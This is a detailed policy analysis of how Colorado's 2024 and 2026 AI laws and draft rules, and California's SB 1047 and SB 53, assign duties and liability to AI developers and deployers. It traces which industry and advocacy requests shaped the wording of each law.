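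On reporting, BSA argued that a warning would often be irrelevant to other customers, because one customer's discriminatory use of a system doesn't make every other use discriminatory. This is true when the customer misused the tool, but if the tool itself is at fault, other customers need to know, and the vendor may be the only company that can tell them. The final text went further than the committee's version by restoring the requirement to report systems that were "reasonably likely" to have caused discrimination.

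The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, told the committee that key parts of the Colorado bill matched Workday's model bill almost verbatim. CDT's counsel Matt Scherer had already criticised that model. CDT objected mainly to the phrase "substantial factor", which it thought vendors could escape with a disclaimer in their marketing. Scherer had said much the same of "controlling factor". CDT asked for a definition covering any use of AI that could alter the outcome of a decision, as in Connecticut. The committee adopted such a definition by amendment that day, and it became law.

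CDT also proposed detailed wording for the notice that a deployer must give. The notice would tell applicants which personal attributes a system measures, by what method, and the "key parameters" that affect its output. The committee's amendment contains nearly the same list in nearly the same order. It also includes CDT's requirement that notices be in every language in which the company normally deals with consumers. This is the closest match of wording in the file, and the proposal came from a critic of industry. CDT's testimony bears the same date as the amendment, so either Rodriguez had CDT's suggestions earlier or both drew on another text. The final Act dropped most of the list and required only a plain-language description of the system, but it kept the requirement to provide notices in those languages.

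CDT failed to win its larger demands, which were for independent auditors to carry out the impact assessments and for people to be able to sue. The Colorado AFL-CIO, the state's trade union federation, went further and opposed the bill because it relied on companies to report on themselves. Its lobbyist, Kjersten Forseth, called self-regulation "a cloak with a dagger hidden in it". Every witness except a group of students wanted the bill changed or stopped, but the committee approved it by three votes to two on party lines.

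### A signature with reservations

Governor Jared Polis signed the Act on 17 May 2024 but sent the legislature a statement saying he worried about its effect on Colorado's technology industry and about a patchwork of state laws. He also objected that the Act regulated the results of using AI regardless of intent, and encouraged lawmakers to reconsider this before it was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. In April, an official from the governor's information technology office had joined the Colorado Chamber of Commerce in suggesting a task force instead of a law.

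Polis, Rodriguez and Attorney General Phil Weiser published a letter in June promising revisions. One would have moved the focus of regulation towards developers of high-risk systems and away from the smaller companies that use them. For a local firm that buys its hiring software, this was the most important promise in the letter. It also led to the following year's argument, because duties taken from deployers would have to go to developers or be dropped.

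A separate bill, HB 1468, created a task force to re-examine the Act. The CHRO Association, a group for heads of human resources, pointed out that this gave lawmakers another session in which to amend it. BSA submitted a redline of the Act on 18 December 2024, and two days later the task force had a set of consolidated industry proposals. The task force's February 2025 report found agreement on some smaller points but firm disagreement on other issues, including the duty of care and the exemption for small businesses.

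The only change to the Act that became law in 2025 was a new starting date, so neither December document's wording became part of the 2024 Act.

### The 2025 bill and the open-weight exemption

Rodriguez introduced SB 25-318 to amend the act on 28 April 2025, again near the end of the session. The bill would have removed the general duty of reasonable care and tied algorithmic discrimination to violations of existing anti-discrimination law. It would also have narrowed the definition of "developer" to exclude some makers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

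There is a reasonable case for that exemption. A company that publishes a model's weights has no contract with most of the people who use the model, can't switch it off, and may never learn that someone has built a hiring tool with it. Start-ups such as Cerkovnik's had raised the issue a year earlier. The committee's 2024 amendment had included an open-source exemption from the duties on model makers, but the exemption became unnecessary when those duties were dropped.

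The counter-argument is that if the software firm built its tool on an exempt model, it would be the only developer in the chain and would alone have to deal with any bias from the original training data. Published weights would let the firm test and retrain the model, which it cannot do with one it rents. But it would still need documentation to learn what data the model was trained on or which tests it had failed.

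Technology companies still considered the bill's requirements too heavy, while consumer advocates resisted giving up protections that had not yet taken effect. On 5 May Rodriguez asked a Senate committee to kill his own bill. Polis and Weiser wanted to postpone the Act until January 2027, but an attempt in the last days of the session to pass a delay also failed.

### The special session of August 2025

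Polis called the legislature back on 21 August 2025, mainly to deal with a budget gap, and put the AI Act on the agenda. Rodriguez proposed replacing the act with a shorter law that would have made developers and deployers jointly and severally liable for certain violations. Either company could have had to pay the full amount, and could then have tried to recover a share from the other.

Under joint liability, if the tool in the hiring example had unlawfully rejected mothers, the state would not have had to establish first whether the fault lay in the software firm's instructions or the employer's settings. Consumer and labour groups favoured it because they did not want each company to be able to blame the other.

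Local businesses, hospitals and schools had a different reason to want developers included. They buy AI tools from large vendors and can rarely inspect the tools or negotiate the contract. A school district, for example, is unlikely to be able to audit the software it buys to help screen teachers. These buyers feared that if developers escaped liability, the responsibility would fall on them as deployers, even for faults they could not find.

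Technology companies objected that they would have to pay for decisions made by customers they don't control. That objection is strong when a customer violates the vendor's terms by using a general chat assistant to choose employees. It is much weaker when the vendor designed and sold the product for hiring, because the vendor chose the purpose and can test for foreseeable bias. A liability rule could distinguish these cases, but its drafters would again have to decide how much weight to give the developer's stated intentions.

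Joint liability might also have helped small deployers less than they hoped. Unless the law forbids it, a vendor with enough bargaining power can require its customers by contract to reimburse it for any damages. The deployer would then still end up paying, even if the state collected from the vendor.

The negotiators nearly reached a compromise but failed to agree on how developers and deployers should share liability. Rodriguez cut his bill down to a postponement of the Act's starting date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. Polis signed it on 28 August. The legislature passed a replacement before the new date, so the 2024 Act never took effect, and no court or attorney general had to decide whether a frontier lab was the developer of a high-risk system.

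## Colorado's 2026 replacement law and the rules that interpret it

Colorado's second general AI law, SB 26-189, keeps the roles of developer and deployer but requires much less of both. Governor Polis signed it on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the legislature left out the 2024 Act's requirements for reasonable care, risk management programmes and impact assessments. Most of the remaining duties concern information. Developers must document their products for deployers, and deployers must tell people when technology influences a decision about them.

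Polis had convened a working group to prepare a replacement, and Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the 2024 Act, sponsored this bill too. The key definitions are identical in the introduced version of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* and the version Polis signed, so they were shaped before any amendments or committee votes could leave a record. The legislature's documents are therefore less useful for tracing influence in 2026 than they were in 2024.

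Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in April 2026 to challenge the 2024 Act. The suit may have made replacing the Act more urgent, but the timing doesn't show that it caused the replacement. Polis had asked for changes on the day he signed the Act, almost two years before the suit.

### Three ways to be a developer

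The law applies to automated decision-making technology (ADMT), which processes personal data and produces an output, such as a score or ranking, that people use in making a decision about an individual. It becomes "covered ADMT" when somebody uses it to materially influence a consequential decision, meaning that the output is more than a minimal factor in the decision and affects the outcome. The definition gives ranking as an example, so it covers the hiring tool if the recruiter relies on the list to any real extent.

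The signed text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* treats a company as a developer if it develops a covered ADMT or makes one commercially available, for instance by selling or licensing it. A consultancy that only resells the hiring tool would therefore be a developer in Colorado, though it would have no role under the Texas law. But the documentation duties concern technology "developed by the developer", so a reseller may count as a developer without having those duties.

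This clause can also make a company a developer because of what its customers do. A product is covered when someone uses it for a consequential decision, whether or not its maker intended that use. In the hiring example, the lab's model processes the CVs and produces the ranking, so the clause, read literally, makes the model a covered ADMT and the lab a developer.

Under the second clause, a company is a developer if it makes a component that is meant for a covered ADMT. It is enough that the company designed, marketed, intended, documented, advertised, configured or contracted the component for that purpose. A lab that advertised its model to makers of recruitment software would be a developer even if its contracts never mentioned recruitment.

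Finally, a company becomes a developer by intentionally and substantially modifying an ADMT so that it becomes a covered one. The change must materially alter the system's use. In the 2024 Act, the test was whether the change created a new foreseeable risk of discrimination. If an employer retrains its hiring tool on past applications and the tool starts to mark down career gaps, the employer would probably have become a developer under the 2024 test. It doesn't become one under the 2026 test, because it used the tool for hiring both before and after the change. The new test is easier to apply, but it no longer depends on whether the change made the tool discriminate.

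### Three ways out

The act's definition of a developer excludes companies that develop an ADMT for research or for internal purposes. An employer that builds its own screening tool and doesn't supply it to anyone else is therefore only a deployer. It still has to notify applicants, but it doesn't have to write documentation for itself.

A company also stops counting as the developer if an unaffiliated person modifies its product in a way that changes the product's use. Suppose a firm sells software that recommends training courses to staff, and a consultancy turns it into a tool for choosing whom to promote. The consultancy becomes the developer in place of the original firm. Article 25 of the EU Act works similarly, but it normally requires the original provider to help the new one, which Colorado's law does not.

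This exclusion is loosely worded. It applies when, among other things, the modification changes the system's "configured" use, and it doesn't require the change to be material. A vendor whose customer had heavily adjusted the settings could argue that it was no longer the developer. That would be a strange result for a product sold to be configured, and a court might well reject the argument.

The exclusion that matters most to a frontier lab is for component makers. A company is not a developer if someone integrates its component into a covered ADMT without the company's "actual knowledge". This makes the exclusion easier to qualify for than if it also counted what the company should have known. The drafters were aware of the difference, because the same list of definitions describes a "material update" as one that a developer "knows or reasonably should know" will affect the product.

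A lab that never asks its customers what they are building is therefore legally safer than one that asks. OpenAI complained in 2022 of much the same problem in the EU Council's misuse clause. In Colorado, the incentive not to ask has limits, because a lab's sales staff will usually know if a large customer makes recruitment software, and the lab would find it hard to deny actual knowledge after negotiating the contract.

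### What a use policy does for a chat tool

The act also removes some chat tools from the definition of ADMT altogether. The exemption covers technology that communicates with consumers in ordinary language to inform them, answer questions or generate content. It has two conditions:

- nobody has contracted, advertised, marketed, configured or intended the technology for use in a consequential decision;
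- an acceptable use policy prohibits using the generated content in such a decision.

The lab has to write the policy, but the act doesn't require it to enforce it or check whether customers follow it. As in Article 25 of the EU Act, a sentence in the terms of use has legal effect on its own. The 2024 Act's version of this exemption had almost no legal effect.

An employer might ignore the policy and tell a general chat assistant to rank applicants. Whether the exemption still applies depends on the words "by a person" in the first condition, which does not specify whose contract, configuration or intention counts. If the employer counts as "a person", its own intention to use the assistant for hiring ends the exemption. The assistant is then a covered ADMT, and the employer is a deployer that must notify applicants. If only the maker's intention counts, the assistant is not an ADMT, so the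 employer is not a deployer and the applicants get no notice. The first reading fits the words better, since the drafters could easily have written "by the developer". It also avoids rewarding an employer for breaking the maker's rules.

### When the lab owes anything

A developer's disclosure duties apply only where it marketed, advertised, configured, contracted, sold or licensed the technology to materially influence a consequential decision. The developer must give deployers a statement of intended uses and known harmful uses, the categories of training data "to the extent known", the known limitations, and instructions for use, monitoring and human review. It must also give deployers what they need to inform consumers, tell deployers about material updates, and keep records for three years.

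So even if the lab is a developer on a literal reading, it usually has nothing to disclose.

| What the lab does | Is it a developer? | What it owes |
|---|---|---|
| Rents out its model on general terms and doesn't know about the hiring tool | Arguable | Nothing |
| Rents it out on general terms and learns about the hiring tool | Arguable, with no actual-knowledge exclusion | Probably nothing |
| Advertises the model to makers of hiring software, or contracts for that use | Yes | Documentation, notice of updates and possibly a share of liability |
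| Sells its own hiring tool to the employer | Yes | The same, with the employer as its direct customer |
| Offers a chat assistant whose policy bars consequential decisions, and an employer uses it for hiring anyway | Arguable | Nothing |

The answer in the second row is only "probably" nothing because, if a contract allows any lawful use, a lawyer could argue that the lab licensed the model for hiring. The developer section also applies when a developer becomes aware that customers are using its product for consequential decisions, if that use is consistent with the "intended and contracted uses". A lab that says nothing about hiring therefore takes more risk than one that forbids it. The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems create the same incentive to write exclusions.

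The act also has a gap in the third row, because a developer owes its documentation to deployers but not to other developers. A lab that contracted with the software firm to supply a model for hiring would owe its documentation to employers it may never have heard of, but the act would give the firm no right to see it. The firm itself only has to describe what it knows about the training data. Similarly, the employer has to give applicants some of the details about the tool only to the extent that the developer has supplied them.

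### Who pays when the tool discriminates

The 2025 negotiations broke down over how developers and deployers should share liability. For claims under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination laws, section 1707 of the new law requires courts to divide fault among developers and deployers according to their "relative fault". The section does not create joint and several liability beyond what existing law permits.

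Suppose an applicant wins $100,000, and the court assigns 70% of the fault to the software firm and 30% to the employer. The firm owes $70,000 and the employer $30,000. If the firm has gone bankrupt, the applicant may recover only the employer's share. Joint liability of the kind Rodriguez proposed in August 2025 could have made the employer pay the full amount. Developers with large assets gain most from the change, and the person discriminated against takes on the risk that one of the companies can't pay.

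A developer is liable under the section only if the deployer used the product in a way the developer had intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. The product must also have materially influenced the decision that broke the law. This limit is fairer than the one in the 2024 Act, where a developer's duty of care covered risks from "intended and contracted" uses. Under the longer list, a developer can't avoid liability through a contract disclaimer if its advertising promised the opposite.

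The section is less clear about fault that lies with the lab. If the model learned to mark down career gaps from its original training data, and the lab isn't a developer, the court can't assign that fault to anyone upstream under the section. The wording suggests that the software firm and the employer would share all of it. The section does preserve any liability the lab may have under other state law.

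Deployers won a ban on certain indemnities, which are contract terms that make one company cover another's losses. The law voids any clause in a contract between a developer and a deployer that makes one pay for the other's own acts or omissions that led to unlawful discrimination, though both can still buy insurance. Without this rule, the software firm could have used its bargaining power to pass its 70% share back to the employer.

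The ban has two limits that help labs. First, a developer that met its documentation duties can still enforce an indemnity if the customer used the product for a purpose the developer neither intended nor sold it for. Second, the ban covers only contracts between developers and deployers and contracts for using ADMT in consequential decisions. A general contract between a lab and a software firm appears to be neither, so the lab could probably still require the firm to reimburse it. The firm could not pass that cost on to the employer in the same way.

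The act does not give individuals a new right to sue, so the applicant has to rely on existing discrimination law. Under the act, neither using an ADMT nor complying with the act itself is a defence to a discrimination claim.

### What BSA welcomed and what it could not remove

BSA, the business software association, wrote to the Senate's business committee on 5 May 2026, nine days before Polis signed the bill. BSA's members now include Workday as well as OpenAI and Cohere, which make general-purpose models. Its *Significant Concerns with Liability Regime and Definitions in SB 189* (2026) welcomed two "notable improvements": developers would no longer have to make disclosures to the attorney general, and their disclosures to customers would be simpler. On 6 May, BSA sent the same arguments to the appropriations committee.

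BSA asked for the first improvement in 2024 but did not get it. By 2026, technology companies, the governor and many Colorado businesses had all pressed for a lighter law, so BSA's request alone cannot explain the change.

BSA objected mainly to section 1707. It argued that developers often don't know how a customer made a decision and can't prevent the customer from discriminating. This is a reasonable objection to making vendors pay for everything their customers do, but the bill made developers liable only for their own share of the fault, and only for uses they had intended or sold the product for. BSA's complaint that the arrangement was "novel" is stronger. The act divides damages by fault but has dropped the duty of care that would have helped a court decide what counts as fault by a developer. BSA spoke well of such a duty in the letter, especially if paired with a list of steps companies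 could take to meet it.

Lawmakers kept the liability section but replaced "other law" with "existing law" throughout it, perhaps to stress that they were not creating a new kind of claim. BSA hadn't asked for that change. BSA also wanted them to revise the definitions of "ADMT," "covered ADMT," "consequential decision," "materially influence," "deployer" and "developer," but all six passed unchanged. The letter offered no replacement wording, which may have made it easier to ignore at the end of a session.

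### The July letter and the August draft

The act requires the attorney general to adopt rules on notices and consumer rights by 1 January 2027, and allows rules on everything else. In June, the Colorado Department of Law (2026), which the attorney general heads, published a list of questions, including whether the definitions of developer and deployer were sufficient and whether the rules should account for other roles. According to the law firm Ogletree, the department also asked how to divide responsibilities when deployers rely on tools that outside vendors operate.

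BSA tried again for what it had failed to win in May, this time with specific wording. Its *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for the Automated Decision-Making Technology (Senate Bill 26-189)* (2026), dated 13 July, pointed out that the act never defines "deploy" and suggested defining it as "to use a covered ADMT". It also asked the attorney general to clarify that a company that makes a general-purpose tool is not a developer when another company uses the tool for a consequential decision. BSA had noticed that, read literally, the first clause can make a lab a developer because of how a customer uses its product.

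BSA was right about the wording, because a company ought to be able to tell from its own conduct whether a law applies to it. But the consequences are smaller than BSA implied in its letter, because the disclosure duties and the liability section already protect developers when customers use a product in ways the developers never intended or sold it for. BSA suggested that the rules could either give examples to clarify who is a developer or narrow "covered ADMT" to technology that is specifically intended or contracted for such decisions. The narrower definition could also have affected deployers. For example, an employer using a general-purpose assistant to rank applicants might not have had to tell the applicants, because the assistant might not have counted as covered ADMT.

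Another technology trade association, CCIA (2026), asked for a presumption that general-purpose AI tools do not trigger the act where a human retains full authority over the decision. A tool used to rank job applicants would then be presumed to fall outside the act if the recruiter had the formal power to disagree with the ranking, even if she never used it. By contrast, the privacy group EPIC (2026), in joint comments with two consumer organisations, welcomed the use of the rulemaking power to protect consumers.

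The Colorado Department of Law's draft of 11 August, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, defines "deploy" as using covered ADMT "in a way that Materially Influences a Consequential Decision". The department therefore accepted that the word needed a definition but chose a narrower one than BSA's. For example, an employer that uses a hiring tool only to schedule interviews, while other customers use it to rank applicants, is not a deployer under the draft. It could be one under BSA's wording, because it uses a product that is covered when others use it.

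The draft definitions contain no exclusion for makers of general-purpose tools.

| BSA's request | Outcome | Grade of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the duty to report discrimination to the attorney general (April 2024) | Absent from the 2026 bill | Unattributed change |
| Drop the developer's duty to explain monitoring (April 2024) | Kept in the 2026 law | Refused request |
| Remove developers' liability for discrimination (May 2026) | Kept | Refused request |
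| Revise six definitions (May 2026) | All six unchanged | Refused request |
| Define "deploy" as "to use a covered ADMT" (July 2026) | Defined more narrowly in the August draft | Movement in the direction asked |
| Exclude makers of general-purpose tools (July 2026) | No exclusion in the August draft's definitions | Refused request |

### The midstream developer

The August draft also created a role that isn't in the act, the midstream developer. This is a company that builds a covered ADMT into its own covered ADMT product and provides that product to another developer or a deployer. The draft would require it to take reasonable steps to obtain the documentation that the component's developer has created under the act, and to make that documentation available to companies further down the chain. The department says the rule is meant to make information flow between the parties. Byte Back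 describes it as extending obligations to midstream developers.

In the department's example, which is close to the hiring example, a company builds an application on third-party large language models and sells it to customers, who put in their own data. The company must obtain the upstream documentation "to the extent possible". If the application is marketed or sold for consequential decisions, the company must also pass that documentation on to its customers.

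The rule closes part of the gap in the act. If the lab contracted to supply a model for hiring, its documentation would now reach the employer through the software firm, the only company that deals with both. But the rule puts the duty on the firm without giving it any power over the lab. A lab that sold its model on general terms doesn't have to write any documentation under the act, so the firm can comply by asking for it and being told that none exists. In the EU, by contrast, Article 53 requires the lab to inform such firms regardless of what they intend to build.

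The example treats a general-purpose language model as a possible ADMT component with its own developer, the reading BSA had asked the department to rule out. For most labs this changes only what they are called, because the act limits developers' duties and a rule cannot remove those limits.

The draft has two problems. It refers to developer documentation created under section 1704, but that section covers what deployers tell consumers, and section 1702 is where developers are required to provide documentation. The duty also seems to apply only when the next company down "further configures" the product, so an employer that used the hiring tool unchanged might get no upstream documents. Describing a vacancy and setting a cut-off may count as configuring, but this is unclear from the draft.

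It is also unclear whether the attorney general can create such a role. The act lets him adopt rules to "implement and clarify" it, and an opponent could argue that a duty to collect another company's documents does more than clarify. The general rulemaking power is in paragraph 5 of section 1706, but the clause that brings some provisions into force early instead lists, apparently by mistake, paragraph 6, which is about adding parties to a lawsuit. Perhaps for that reason, the department also cites the rulemaking power in the 2024 Act.

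No published request asks for a role that matches the midstream developer. BSA's 2026 paper on the value chain proposes a similar role, the integrator, but BSA didn't mention integrators in its July letter, although the department had asked about other roles. The new role is therefore best classed as an unattributed change. The department's questions suggest that its staff were already thinking about chains of vendors.

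Other parts of the August draft strengthen the employer's position against its vendor but also add to its duties. Developers would have to state which types of consequential decision their product is and isn't intended for, and cite the legal authority for withholding any information. But a deployer would break the rules if it could not explain how the tool had influenced a decision. If neither the firm nor the lab could explain why the model ranked one applicant below another, the employer would be the one in violation. Employers therefore have a strong reason to demand explanations before they buy, although a small employer may find that no vendor offers them.

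### The October draft and its critics

On the *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page, the Colorado Attorney General had promised a revised draft by 23 September that would take account of comments received by 4 September. The interim draft came out on 6 October, 20 days before the 26 October hearing announced in the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026).

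There is no developer or deployer without a covered product, and a product is covered only if it materially influences a decision. In the August draft, the department offered two possible standards for material influence and asked the public to choose, according to the law firm Seyfarth. It chose the second in the interim draft. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business federation, supported that choice. The Chamber had also filed comments in July.

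The Chamber objected that the standard's presumption confuses correlation with causation. The interim draft presumes material influence if the output concerns the person, the decision-maker has reviewed it, and it is consistent with the outcome. A recruiter who studies every CV and independently prefers the applicants whom the tool ranked highest would trigger the presumption simply because her choices matched its ranking.

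That can happen, but the presumption is rebuttable, and the employer can point to her independent review of substantial information. The employer also holds the records that would show what she did. Without a presumption, the attorney general would have to prove what a recruiter was thinking when she read a ranking, and very few tools would count as covered. The draft differs greatly from California's rules, which BSA had urged Colorado to follow. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that California's rules apply only when a business makes a decision without human involvement, and that having a trained reviewer with authority to change the result can be enough to avoid them.

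The Chamber's other main complaint is about how much deployers are expected to know about their suppliers. Under the interim draft, a deployer must name the sources of the personal data used about a consumer. The draft presumes that the deployer knows where its vendors got the data, including any source behind a data broker. A deployer that doesn't hold relevant data itself has fifteen days to give the consumer a list of the third parties that do. The Chamber wants deployers to name only categories of sources or, failing that, only the supplier they deal with directly.

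Tracing every source would be a real burden for an employer with many vendors. But if the software firm added information from a broker to an applicant's CV, the applicant can't correct a mistake at its source without knowing who supplied it. The employer could require the firm to disclose its sources as a condition of the purchase. The Chamber's proposal would let the employer stop tracing at the software firm, which has no duty to answer applicants. It might be better to require the vendor to trace the data, but the act gives consumers rights only against deployers.

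EPIC and its allies complained to the department of the opposite problem, that some provisions would help deployers evade responsibility, though they called the proposed rules a positive step. Kara Williams, EPIC's counsel, testified at the hearing that many of the draft rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility". Both sides focused on deployers in these comments, which is understandable given how few duties the act gives developers. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups from technology, banking and other industries also used the hearing to ask for more time and to warn of conflicts with existing laws.

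The attorney general's final rules will determine whether the midstream developer becomes a binding role. The act sets an unconditional start date of 1 January 2027, although Davis Polk describes that date as depending on the attorney general finishing the required rules in time.

### Whether anyone will enforce it

Mills wrote in October that enforcement was suspended because of xAI's lawsuit. The suit challenged the 2024 Act, so a suspension would have affected that law. The Act's start had been postponed to 30 June 2026, and the signed version of SB 26-189 repeals the old text only from 1 January 2027. Under those dates, the old duties could apply for six months, but Zweifel-Keegan calls the 2024 Act "never implemented".

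There is little evidence that the suspension will extend to the new law. In its cover letter to the interim draft, the department promised that the attorney general would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. He would hardly need to make that promise if a court order or an agreement already prevented him from enforcing the act. On 20 November Zweifel-Keegan described 1 January as the real start of compliance. The attorney general will therefore probably be free to enforce the new law from that date, although xAI or another company could still challenge it.

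The Chamber was not satisfied with the cover letter, since a policy statement doesn't bind the attorney general later. It asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the date the first duties take effect, or a grace period written into the rules. Until 2030, the act already requires the attorney general in most cases to give a company notice of a fixable violation and sixty days to fix it, unless the violation was knowing or repeated.

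He also has few staff to enforce the act. Only he can enforce the duties companies owe to consumers and to each other, and the legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the act would require 0.4 of a full-time position.

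## Frontier developers in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that apply to companies that have trained a very large AI model, regardless of what people use it for. Under Colorado's law, by contrast, a company's duties depend largely on how its product is used. Most of the duties in the three states' laws apply only if the company also has high revenue. The three laws are meant to prevent catastrophes, such as a biological attack planned with a model's help, so it hardly matters whether the company sold the model as a chat assistant or a coding tool.

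### SB 1047 and its two thresholds

California's first attempt was SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The amended text, listed in the AGORA database of AI laws and bills as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The developer was the company that trained such a model.

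A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model would also have become a developer if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. For a model with 100 billion parameters, that is about 50 trillion tokens of additional training. The software firm in the hiring example, with its 50,000 old job applications, would have used a millionth of that. The threshold was close to the EU's one-third test for the smallest covered models, but unlike the EU's, it did not rise with the size of the original model.

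Below the threshold, the fine-tuner had no duties, and the original lab was supposed to remain responsible for what the bill called "covered model derivatives". These included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software, but the definition included fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. Under the literal text, a copy fine-tuned for $10,000 to remove its safeguards was neither a covered model nor a derivative, unless it was also combined with other software. This was almost certainly a drafting error, since the bill elsewhere required labs to plan for unsafe modifications.

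Developers would have had to write a safety and security protocol before training and be able to shut the model down. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a chemical weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. From 2026, they would have had to hire an outside auditor every year.

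### What labs and investors asked for in 2024

The debate over SB 1047 is better documented than most because companies sent lawmakers long letters. The bill changed soon afterwards. Anthropic (2024), the lab that makes the Claude models, wrote on 23 July that it would support the bill if lawmakers amended it. It accepted that labs should share responsibility for what others do with their models. Anthropic argued that a laptop maker can't stop a terrorist from using its product, but a lab can train a model to refuse, so it has a duty to look into catastrophic uses and take reasonable steps against them. OpenAI had argued almost the opposite about GPT-3 in its 2022 white paper for EU officials.

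Anthropic wanted a different kind of enforcement. It proposed that companies publish safety plans whose content the state would not prescribe, and that the state mostly punish missing plans and false statements. It also proposed that a company share liability if its poor plan contributed to a catastrophe.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which invests in many AI start-ups, opposed the bill. On 2 August it called the thresholds "arbitrary and shifting" and rightly complained that the rule on fine-tuning had no minimum cost. It counted at least three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations, but those models had used that much in their original training, and the bill applied this lower threshold only to fine-tuning. The firm also objected to penalties of 10% of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

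Other critics said the bill put responsibility on the wrong company, or on too few companies. In a May 2024 coalition letter, the software association SIIA (2024) complained that the bill "almost exclusively focuses on developer liability" and ignores the rest of the value chain. A letter posted by Mozilla (2024), the maker of the Firefox browser, asked lawmakers to divide responsibility between developers and deployers according to what each can do to cause or prevent harm. Meta complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*.

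Wiener amended SB 1047 on 15 August. Calvin explained the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group behind the bill.

| Request | SB 1047 after the August amendments | Grade of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Count the quality of a lab's safety plan in judging whether it took reasonable care (Anthropic) | Added in very similar terms | Close to adopted wording |
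| Abolish the planned Frontier Model Division (Anthropic) | Abolished, with its main powers moved to an existing agency | Movement in the direction asked |
| Make a fine-tuner a developer only from $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever is greater (Anthropic) | A permanent $10 million minimum, without the 10% rule | Movement in the direction asked |
| Drop uniform pricing for computing and models (Anthropic) | Dropped after feedback from start-ups and larger companies | Unattributed change |
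| Allow 15 days to report incidents (Anthropic) | Still 72 hours | Refused request |
| Drop the duty on cloud companies to identify large customers (Anthropic) | Kept | Refused request |

The amendments also made clear that a company became a developer only if it did the full amount of fine-tuning itself. This protected start-ups that build on open models, because they often can't measure how much fine-tuning a model has already had.

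On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill was now "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". Anthropic thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs but was not certain. OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener the same day to oppose the bill, arguing that Congress should regulate frontier models because they raise questions of national security. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported Wiener's reply that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill".

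There is a serious case for leaving chemical and biological weapons to federal agencies, which have the expertise. OpenAI suggested that states could instead deal with matters such as "potential bias in hiring". Three months earlier, Colorado had passed a law on biased decisions, after removing its duties on the makers of general-purpose models. If other states had followed OpenAI's suggestion with laws like Colorado's, OpenAI's customers would have had most of the duties.

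### Newsom's case against size

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected to how the bill decided who was covered. He wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model without considering whether anyone was using it in a high-risk setting.

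The two complaints support different remedies. If small models can be dangerous, a law needs to cover more developers, perhaps by testing what their models can do. If danger depends on the setting, the law should regulate deployers. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, rejected the second remedy in his blog post *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*. He argued that once a lab had developed a system unsafely, nobody could enforce restrictions on how people used it. This argument is most convincing for models with published weights, since a lab that runs a model on its own servers can at least cut off a customer.

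### SB 53 and its two kinds of developer

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, which reported in June 2025. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was meant to carry out the group's recommendations. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and adds a revenue test, so its coverage depends even more on size than that of the bill he rejected. It imposes much lighter duties, mainly to write plans, follow them and disclose information.

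The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, a method of training a model through rewards. A "frontier developer" is a person who has trained or started to train such a model. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

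| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers also |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | No duty | Publish a "frontier AI framework" for managing catastrophic risk, follow it and review it every year |
| Release of a new model | Publish a short report with the model's intended uses and general restrictions | Summarise the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
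| Internal use | Report critical safety incidents | Send the state summaries of risk assessments |
| Incidents | Report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No further duty |
| Public statements | Make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk | Make none about following the framework |
| Employees | Don't punish safety staff for protected disclosures | Provide an anonymous way to report concerns |

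The framework must explain how the lab decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, but the lab chooses its own thresholds and safeguards. Once the lab has published the framework, breaking it can cost up to $1 million per violation. This gives labs a reason to write vague frameworks, which are harder to violate. The statute reduces this incentive a little by requiring every framework to cover ten subjects, including cybersecurity and the use of outside evaluators.

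These civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller lab that trained a frontier model and published no report would violate the act but face no civil penalty under it. The whistleblower protections, however, let an employee sue a frontier developer of any size.

### Models that stay inside the lab

Under SB 53, a company can be a frontier developer as soon as it begins training a model, whereas most definitions in other AI laws depend on the company supplying something to others. The difference matters because a lab may use a new model for months to write software or do research before anyone outside can buy it.

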